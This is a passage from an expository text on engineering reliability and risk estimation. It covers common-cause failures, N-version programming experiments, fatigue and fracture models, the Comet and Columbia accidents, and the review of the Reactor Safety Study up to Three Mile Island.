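### Separation, diversity and the Browns Ferry fire

Designers reduce β by removing what the components have in common. Separation means placing them in different rooms with different cable routes, so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. Diversity means using components of different designs or makes, so that a defect in one is less likely to be in the other. Both are needed, because identical pumps in separate rooms can have the same faulty bearing, and different pumps in one room can flood together.

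A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed how separation can fail. On 22 March 1975, workers were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall near the control room. One used a candle to look for draughts, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. Unit 1 had several emergency cooling systems, each with its own pumps, but their power and control cables ran through the same area, so the fire disabled all of the systems. Operators kept the reactor core covered with water with pumps outside the emergency systems, and the fuel did not melt.

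The fire happened between the draft and the final version of the Reactor Safety Study. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team had considered large electrical fires for the draft but had not calculated their contribution to the risk. For the final report, it added the accident sequence and concluded that the overall results did not change significantly. Even if that conclusion is right, the team quantified the sequence only after a fire at a real plant, and no such event would prompt analysts to quantify a shared cause that has never occurred.

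### Human error

The same technician may maintain both pumps, or the same faulty procedure may apply to both. Ma and colleagues estimate α₂ at 0.0194 for motor-driven pump failures with human causes, nearly twice the overall figure. This category includes accidental actions, poor maintenance, departures from procedure and inadequate procedures.

Human reliability analysis assigns probabilities to such errors so that they can enter a fault tree as basic events. In a widely used method from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC, the analyst divides a job into steps and looks up a base error probability for each one, such as about 0.003 for skipping an item on a long checklist. The analyst raises this probability for stress, time pressure or poor instructions, and lowers the chance of an uncorrected error if a colleague is likely to notice the mistake.

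Swain and Guttmann also give formulas for how much one error raises the probability of the next. If an error has probability N on its own, its probability after a previous error is (1 + 19N)/20 when the analyst judges the dependence to be low, (1 + 6N)/7 when it is moderate and (1 + N)/2 when it is high. Suppose a technician has a 0.003 chance of leaving a pump's valve closed after servicing it, and then services a second pump. If the errors were independent, the chance of disabling both pumps would be 0.000009. It is about 0.00016 with low dependence and about 0.0015 with high dependence, so the analyst's choice between the two changes the result by almost a factor of ten.

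In the late 2000s, researchers compared such estimates with the behaviour of real operators. Fourteen crews went through simulated accidents at the Halden laboratory in Norway, and about a dozen teams of analysts predicted their performance without seeing the results. The teams' probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and the analysts missed some of the reasons why crews had trouble. A later study on an American simulator found that analysts using the same method also disagreed. Simulators can check only large error probabilities, because even if none of fourteen crews makes a particular error, its true rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

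### Why software fits badly

Two pumps of the same make usually fail at different times because they wear differently. Software does not wear out, and identical copies of a program all make the same mistake when given the same input. Copies of one AI model would too. β is effectively 1 for such copies, so adding a second one protects only against hardware failure.

The usual way of estimating β is also hard to apply. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, note that most common-cause models rely on operating data. They instead look for what would cause redundant software to fail together, and group the components that share a cause. Ma and colleagues report that the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory in 2024 to study whether operating records could support estimates for digital control systems. The study was unfinished in July 2026.

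If identical copies don't help, engineers can try N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million.

Even when programmers never speak to each other, their versions may not fail independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 7% chance of failing on any one of them, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.0007 of inputs. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives 0.00000049 for the chance that both fail together, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.07², or 0.000049, a hundred times higher.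 In general, the product is too low by the variance, across inputs, of the probability that a version fails. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA set out this model in 1985.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared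 the results with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence of failures at the 99% confidence level, and their test statistic was more than forty times the value needed to do so.

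Voting still lowered the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for groups of three. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001.

When one version failed, another version chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time, which is close to the β for American pumps. The rate varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Many other pairs never failed together. An engineer with only two versions and no million-input test could not tell how often they would fail together.

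About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Two versions with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

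### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. About four years later, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had followed no disciplined process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. A UCLA experiment with six versions, a 64-page specification and stricter rules had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that UCLA's specification was long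 because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's most important point was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, which doesn't test whether versions fail independently. A voting system fails when several versions go wrong on the same input, and faults that look unrelated and are in different parts of the code can cause this. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested independence in any other way.

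Joseph had a better argument about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter could at least detect the disagreement. They replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. Detecting disagreement is much more useful when a system has a safe state to fall back on. Their original paper describes railway signals in Gothenburg that turn red when two programs disagree, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnects so that the crew can use backup procedures.

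A NASA-led group that included Kelly also rejected independence after testing 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that the independence of physical wear in hardware does not automatically carry over to software. Knight and Leveson conceded that all these experiments used students and that a single application could not settle the matter for all programs. They claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

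For decades, people used N-version programming mostly for safety-critical systems, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions again. Versions written by the same language model share its training, so there is even less reason to assume that they fail independently.

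### Why testing cannot establish independence

These experiments could reject independence because the programs failed often enough to produce data. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could confirm independence for programs reliable enough to fly an aircraft.

In one example, three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the same individual failure rates are consistent with any probability from zero to about 10⁻². The claim of extreme reliability therefore depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

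To replace the assumption of independence with evidence, a tester would have to measure how often versions fail together. The system fails at least as often as any given pair of versions fails together, because the pair outvotes the third version. If the system must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, each pair must also fail together less often than that, and showing this for a pair takes as much testing as showing it for the whole system.

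Using the beta-factor model to show that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the pair directly. Suppose two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, which testing can establish. For joint failures to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours, β, the fraction of one version's failures that the other shares, must be below 10⁻⁵. By the 3/N rule, showing this at 95% confidence requires 300,000 failures of one version with no simultaneous failure of the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the test would last three billion hours.

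A shorter test with no joint failures can be badly misleading. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

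Butler and Finelli also thought engineers could not simply assume that separately written programs fail independently. They accepted independence for isolated hardware because separate housings and power supplies give a physical reason to expect that one breakdown will not cause or accompany another. They found no comparable reason for programs, since programmers working separately can still make the same mistake. A more general model could include a formula for joint failures, but the formula would need justification. They saw little hope of deriving it from fundamental laws, because programming errors come from human reasoning, and experiments could confirm it only at failure rates high enough to observe.

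## Physical models of structural failure

Unlike programming errors, the bending, cracking and breaking of metal follow physical laws, which engineers can work out by testing small samples in a laboratory. They can then use those laws to estimate how often a wing or a reactor vessel will break, even if none of its kind has ever broken.

### Load and strength

A part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Engineers call the boundary between survival and failure a limit state, and describe it with the margin

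g = R − S,

where R is the part's strength and S is the stress that the load produces in it. The part survives as long as g is positive. Both quantities vary, because no two castings are identical and no two flights meet the same gusts, so the analyst wants the probability that g is negative.

If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then g does too. Its mean is the difference between the two means μ, and its variance is the sum of the two variances σ². The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero:

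β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²).

The failure probability is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve more than β standard deviations below its mean. This β is unrelated to the common-cause fraction of the same name.

Suppose a bracket has a mean strength of 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 30, and the stress in it has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 25. β is 200 / 39.05, or 5.12, and the failure probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The engineer estimates this probability by breaking a few dozen samples and recording stresses in service. Outcome sampling would need about 20 million brackets without a failure to support the same figure, by the 3/N rule.

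The failure probability is very sensitive to the spread in strength. If the standard deviation of the strength is 40 instead of 30, β falls to 4.24 and the failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than 70 times higher. The ratio of average strength to average load is still 1.67, so an engineer who looked only at that ratio would see no difference. A few dozen samples can't reliably distinguish between these two standard deviations. If 30 samples have a measured standard deviation of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 24 to 40.

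The shape of the curve is a bigger concern than its width. In the first calculation, most failures happen when an unusually weak bracket meets an unusually high load, with both near 382 megapascals. Only about one bracket in 24,000 is that weak, and no laboratory tests that many. The analyst has therefore measured only the middle of the distribution and assumed that the tail follows the same formula.

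Suppose one bracket in 10,000 has a casting flaw that lowers its expected strength to 350. About a tenth of the flawed brackets would fail, and the overall failure probability would be 10⁻⁵, or 67 times the original estimate. A laboratory that broke 300 brackets would have a 97% chance of testing no flawed ones. Manufacturers can remove some of these tails with a proof test, in which they load every part beyond its working load and reject any that break or bend, whatever the cause of the weakness.

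### How cracks grow

Strength also changes with use. A part that easily survives one load may break after the same load has come and gone thousands of times, because a small crack lengthens a little each time. This is fatigue. In the early 1960s, the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that a simple formula describes the growth of such cracks over much of their lives:

da/dN = C (ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Y Δσ √(πa).

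Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle. Y is a factor close to 1 that depends on the shape of the part. ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how severely each cycle loads the metal at the crack's tip. Engineers find C and m by growing cracks in laboratory samples. For metals, m is often around 3, so doubling the stress range makes a crack of a given length grow about eight times faster.

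Adding up the growth from an initial length a₀ to a critical length a_c, at which the part snaps, gives the part's remaining life. For m = 3,

N = 2 (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / [C (Y Δσ √π)³].

Suppose an aluminium fuselage panel goes through one load cycle per flight, with a stress range of 100 megapascals, C = 10⁻¹⁰ (with lengths in metres) and Y = 1. If the alloy fractures at a stress intensity of 30 megapascals times the square root of a metre, the critical crack is about 29 millimetres long. A crack that starts at 1 millimetre takes about 92,000 flights to reach that length, and the first 63,000 only bring it to 5 millimetres. If the stress is 20% higher than the engineer believed, the total drops to 51,000 flights.

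Damage tolerance is a design approach based on this calculation. Engineers assume that the structure already contains cracks, and design it to carry its loads until inspectors find them. If inspectors can reliably see a crack of 5 millimetres, they have about 30,000 flights to catch it before the panel breaks. An inspection every 15,000 flights gives them two chances. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. But sealant that hides a crack from the first inspector will probably hide it from the second too, so the misses may not be independent, as with redundant pumps, and more than 1% of cracks could get past both inspections.

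The US Air Force adopted damage tolerance after an F-111 lost a wing in December 1969. The wing failed after only about 100 flight hours because inspectors had missed a manufacturing flaw in a steel fitting. The aircraft's designers had relied on a safe life, a number of hours within which fatigue cracks should not appear, which gave no protection against a crack present from the start. US regulators adopted damage tolerance for new airliners in 1978.

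The calculation normally follows one crack at a time, but cracks can also join up. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights lost a large section of its upper fuselage after many small cracks at neighbouring rivets had joined. The Paris law also describes very short cracks poorly, and it doesn't account for how a single heavy load can slow a crack's growth for thousands of cycles by stretching the metal around its tip. A test that includes such loads may overstate how long a part will last without them.

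### From coupons to a whole aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers check their calculations by testing specimens of increasing size. They start with coupons, which are small strips of material, and break hundreds or thousands of them. They then test joints and stiffened panels, whole components such as a tailplane, and finally a complete airframe. Each step adds effects that were missing from the one before, such as the way a load spreads around a door. Manufacturers test fewer specimens as the size grows, because few companies can afford to break more than one or two airframes.

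For a part whose loss would bring down the aircraft, American rules require a design strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. Without assuming a particular strength distribution, an engineer can test 299 samples and use the lowest result, a sample size that follows from the exact zero-failure formula. This establishes where the weakest 1% begins, but the bracket's failures came from much further down the tail of the distribution.

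Aircraft certification rules set two levels of load. Limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect in service within the aircraft's operating envelope, which is the range of conditions for which the aircraft is designed and its safety argument holds. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load, for at least three seconds without failing.

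The factor of 1.5 dates from the 1930s. It leaves room for higher loads than expected, material weaker than the samples and mistakes in the stress calculations. Nobody derived it from a target failure probability, and it doesn't imply one. In the bracket example, the same ratio of strength to load gave failure probabilities that differed by a factor of 70.

Full-scale tests give some idea of how accurate the calculations are. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154% of limit load. The wing of an Airbus A380 broke in 2006 at about 145%, a little short of the requirement. Airbus strengthened the wing and justified the change by analysis, without breaking a second airframe. An error of a few percent is very good for a new structure of that size. However, each test measures the strength of only one airframe, so it gives little information about how much others will vary.

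Manufacturers test another airframe for fatigue, and apply the loads of at least two planned lifetimes to allow for variation between aircraft. Engineers also learn from the test where cracks begin, so inspectors know where to look.

### Reactor vessels under thermal shock

Aircraft makers can test an airframe until it breaks, but the safety of the steel vessel around a reactor core is harder to validate. Its failure could be disastrous, no commercial reactor vessel has ever burst, and the steel changes over decades in a way that a short test on a new vessel can't reproduce. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel brittle, so it has to be hotter to resist cracking. If an accident sends cold water into a hot vessel, the inner surface cools and contracts while the rest of the wall is still hot, which puts the surface under tension. If the pressure is also high, a small surface crack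 could run through the wall.

Something close to this happened at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978. An operator dropped a light bulb into a control panel, and the short circuit cut power to many instruments. The reactor cooled by about 170 °C in just over an hour while its pressure stayed high. The vessel was only a few years old, and it didn't crack.

Probabilistic fracture mechanics estimates how often an older vessel would. It needs four kinds of input:

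- the accidents that could cool the vessel quickly, with their frequencies from a PRA and a history of temperature and pressure for each
- the neutron dose at each point of the wall
- the chemistry of the steel, especially copper and nickel, which affect how brittle it becomes
- the number, size and position of flaws in the welds and plates.

Analysts for the NRC use Oak Ridge National Laboratory's FAVOR program, which generates a simulated vessel with flaws in its wall by Monte Carlo sampling. For each accident, it calculates the temperature and stress through the wall minute by minute, then uses them to calculate the stress intensity K at the tip of each flaw. It compares K with the toughness of the steel at that point to calculate the chance that a crack starts. It then determines whether the crack would stop in the hotter, tougher steel deeper in the wall or run all the way through. After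 repeating this for many thousands of vessels, the program multiplies the chance of a through-wall crack in each accident by the frequency of that accident and adds up the results.

Toughness varies even within one piece of steel, so the comparison gives a probability. A standard formula for reactor steels is

P(crack starts) = 1 − exp{−[(K − 20) / (K₀ − 20)]⁴}, where K₀ = 31 + 77 e^(0.019(T − T₀)).

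T is the temperature of the steel in degrees Celsius, and T₀ is a reference temperature that rises as neutrons embrittle the steel. If a flaw has a K of 50 when the steel is at its reference temperature, it has about a 1.3% chance of starting to crack. If further years of operation raise the reference temperature by 50 °C, the chance for the same flaw in the same accident rises to 25%.

The NRC's alternative rule of 2010 rests on a limit of one through-wall crack per million reactor-years. The agency chose that limit on the cautious assumption that any such crack would lead to a large early release of radioactivity. To comply, plant owners compare the embrittlement and flaws in their vessel with limits the NRC derived from FAVOR calculations, rather than running FAVOR themselves. For the three plants the NRC studied in detail, the estimated frequency of these cracks stayed well below one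 in a million per year even after 60 years of operation.

No vessel failures exist to compare with that estimate, but engineers can check most of what goes into it. Operators keep samples of vessel steel near the reactor core, where they become brittle sooner than the vessel wall, and periodically test them by breaking them. Researchers cut up vessels that had seen little or no service to count the flaws in their welds. In the 1970s and 1980s, Oak Ridge engineers chilled thick, cracked steel cylinders, and the cracks started and stopped growing roughly as the theory predicted. The calculation takes its accident frequencies from a PRA, so it may also leave out accidents the analysts didn't think of.

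### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether a program like FAVOR solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations are right for the purpose, and it requires experiments. A program can pass verification with the wrong equations, and it can match an experiment by accident if a coding error cancels an error in the physics. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the calculated answer may be from the true one, given what is imprecise or unknown.

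American nuclear weapons laboratories depend heavily on all three. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. The laboratories began developing a common method to replace them in 2001, according to a 2006 report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each year, according to the National Academies, the directors of the three laboratories tell the Secretary of Energy in writing whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. Their evidence includes computer simulations, records of old explosive tests, inspections of ageing weapons and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

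The method is called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Analysts divide the working of a weapon into stages and define a performance gate for each, a range that some measured quantity must reach. For instance, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the lowest expected value of the quantity minus the threshold it must exceed. The uncertainty U is how much lower the quantity might be plus how much higher the threshold might be. Confidence that the weapon will meet the gate depends on the ratio M/U, which should be well above 1.

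Suppose the first stage releases at least 130 units of energy, give or take 10, and the second needs 100, give or take 10. Then the margin M is 30, the uncertainty U is 20 and the ratio is 1.5. The probability of failure at that ratio depends on what "give or take" means. If both uncertainties are normal and 10 units is one standard deviation, the chance of failure is about 1.7%. If 10 units is two standard deviations, it is about one in 90,000. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of an assessment published in 2009, found that the laboratories had no agreed convention on this and treated their uncertainties as outer bounds. The assessment notes that the true distributions may have tails beyond those bounds, and that the bounds come from approximations.

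It also warns against mixing up two kinds of uncertainty, with an example that resembles the common-cause problem. In one case, loose manufacturing makes a random 10% of weapons fail. In the other, all the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that a physical constant has a value that makes them all fail. Using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first case, but in the second it stays at 90% however many are used.

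The National Research Council carried out the assessment for the Academies at the request of Congress. It called the method "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more, but found that they had not identified all the performance gates and that the results still depended on the judgment of experienced designers. According to another National Academies chapter, *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the 2007 review explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure for each type of warhead.

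Most of the laboratories' work on uncertainty had gone into varying the inputs of their simulations to see how the outputs changed. This cannot reveal physics that is missing from the program, and the National Academies listed missing or crudely modelled physics among the main limits on the simulations. Only comparison with experiments can measure the resulting error. Even then, the Academies point out, there is no clear way to tell whether a new case is close enough to the tested ones for the error to be similar. The National Research Council thought a new warhead could in principle enter service without an explosive test if its design was "sufficiently close" to tested ones, and asked the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness.

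### The Comet's test specimen

Aircraft engineers had already learned how hard it is to judge closeness. The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised at twice the height of other airliners, so the difference in pressure between its cabin and the air outside was about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the airline grounded the fleet, engineers modified every part they suspected, and flights resumed in late March. A second Comet broke up near Naples on 8 April.

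According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested sections of the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the British licensing authority believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

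When doubts about fatigue arose in 1953, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the Comet's front test section. By September the skin had failed at the corner of a window, after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company wanted a life of around 10,000, so the margin looked ample. The Comet later lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

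After the second accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a complete Comet in a water tank and simulated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and it failed after the equivalent of another 1,830, again from a crack at the corner of a window. The total of 3,060 was about a sixth of what de Havilland's specimen had survived. The researchers thought it might correspond to only 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other sources of fatigue.

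The earlier pressure tests had probably strengthened de Havilland's specimen. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corners of the windows stretched permanently, while the skin around it sprang back when the pressure fell. The corners then carried less stress at normal pressure, so cracks grew more slowly. The tank aircraft had never been pressurized beyond one and a third times its working pressure, and neither accident aircraft had been through de Havilland's higher tests. The court called this strengthening "at any rate a partial explanation". Its expert advisers gave another possible reason. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead near the critical windows, which could have changed the stresses around them.

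De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the specimen's life, but he thought the margin was large enough to cover this. The court considered his judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. The margin would have covered ordinary variation. Nominally identical structures under high stress can differ ninefold in fatigue life, and if the specimen had been the strongest in such a range, the weakest cabin would still have lasted 2,000 flights. Both aircraft failed well before that, which suggests that the specimen was outside the range of the cabins it was supposed to represent.

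Stress calculations could have revealed the danger earlier. De Havilland had estimated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. Measurements on the tank aircraft led to an estimate of 43,000 right at the edge, about two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. De Havilland at first found this hard to believe, because it implied that its own specimen had survived 86,000 at double pressure, well beyond the breaking point. The same permanent stretching explains the specimen's survival, because it prevents stress from rising in proportion to pressure.

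The tank test alone did not convince Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board. He treated 3,000 flights as a fair average life and thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000. A researcher from the Royal Aircraft Establishment replied that the three aircraft's lives differed by little more than a factor of three, which was well within normal variation. Wreckage from the Elba aircraft did more to settle the question, because it showed signs of fatigue beside a window on top of the cabin, where the break-up had begun.

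British requirements changed as a result. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes a 1956 revision requiring the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that has not undergone strength tests.

### Crater and Columbia's foam strike

The Comet's engineers tested a specimen that differed from the real aircraft in a way they underestimated. In 2003, engineers working on the space shuttle Columbia applied a formula to an impact far larger than any used to calibrate it. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to estimate the damage from film of the launch.

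They used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, traced it to a 1966 formula for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ is its density. V is the part of the debris's speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from fitting the formula to experiments. For debris of a given shape, material and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, however large the diameter is.

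The experiments had used projectiles of up to three cubic inches, fired at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger ones because engineers did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. In the engineers' analysis, the piece that struck Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest projectile tested. Its speed and density were within the equation's limits, but its diameter was three times the maximum. The equation gives an answer for any diameter, and nothing in the result shows when it has no evidence behind it.

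Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because they regarded the formula as conservative. It did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and it had predicted more damage than occurred in the calibration tests. But those tests had shown it to be conservative only for small debris, and the CAIB found that its accuracy beyond those tests was unknown.

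The main problem turned out to be the front edge of the wing, not the tiles. For the edge's reinforced carbon panels, the engineers used a similar formula that others had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that a panel would survive. Some of them were uneasy, but nobody analyzed the wing edge further, partly because engineers had long believed that foam could not harm it.

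Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that on 7 July investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a wing-edge panel at 777 feet per second. The foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across, a size that surprised the people running the test. The investigators concluded that foam had fatally damaged Columbia's wing edge.

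The engineers therefore had warnings from both formulas and used judgment to explain them away. A better model would have helped, but so would a rule for handling events outside a model's calibrated range. The board found a similar habit elsewhere in the programme. Bolt catchers trap pieces of the bolts that release the booster rockets. According to the board's findings, as Spaceflight Now published them, engineers had never tested the version that flew and had certified it by extrapolating from tests on similar ones.

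## How the estimates compared with later accidents

The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have now run for about a hundred times as long as American plants had at the time of the study. Several cores have melted since then, so the estimate can be compared with events. The Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX allow similar comparisons outside nuclear power.

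### The Lewis review

The study's first serious test was an outside review. Congressman Morris Udall objected that people were using the study as proof that reactors were safe, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method "sound" and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure its factor-of-five error range was too narrow.

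Lewis and colleagues found that the estimate could be too low, because Rasmussen's team had too little data on some failures and no adequate way to quantify failures with a common cause. It could also be too high, because the team had chosen cautious values for many uncertain numbers and had not accounted for operators improvising, as the crew at Browns Ferry did during the fire. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human actions that start accidents added as little to the risk as the team claimed.

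The hardest question was completeness, or whether the risk model included every scenario that mattered. Nobody can list every possible accident, so the group asked whether the study might have missed sequences that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication. The group also thought that if the study had missed a major type of accident, its early stages might have begun to show up in plant records. Some members concluded that missing sequences could raise the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel of Princeton University disagreed, and doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could show. His caution seems justified, because American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, and a type of accident whose early stages appear once in 1,000 reactor-years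 could easily have left no trace.

In January 1979, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent Congress a policy statement saying the agency no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still let its staff use the method to compare accident sequences and designs. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* quotes a senior official who remembered the decision as having "a chilling effect on the staff".

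EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, replied that the study's estimate could be at most four times too low, and was probably 12 times too high. It agreed that the error range was too narrow, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) used the operating record of water-cooled reactors around the world and in the US Navy to defend the same limit of four. If the estimate were four times too low, the true rate would be one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 15,000 reactor-years without a melt. That is several times what those reactors had accumulated, so their record alone could not establish the limit with that confidence.

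### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Their instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

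Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and operator errors among the largest contributors to the risk. A committee reviewing the NRC's successor to the study, with Rasmussen among its members, said that the accident was of the most probable type in the study's analysis of a similar reactor and in effect confirmed a prediction (Taylor, 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). The match was only partial, because the analysts had identified the right kind of leak and the right safeguard but not the reason the safeguard would fail. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) points out that the study's estimate for loss of emergency cooling did not allow for control-room instruments that misled the operators.

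Even so, the ranking could have helped. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the importance of small leaks and human error. There had also been a near miss in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so the fuel survived. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis had proposed an outside body to investigate minor reactor incidents, as accident investigators do for aircraft.

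The study also overestimated the consequences. Within a year, several researchers noticed that the plant had released far less radioactive material than the study's models implied. According to Taylor, the accident reversed the NRC's policy, and its staff increasingly relied on PRA.

### Counting core melts

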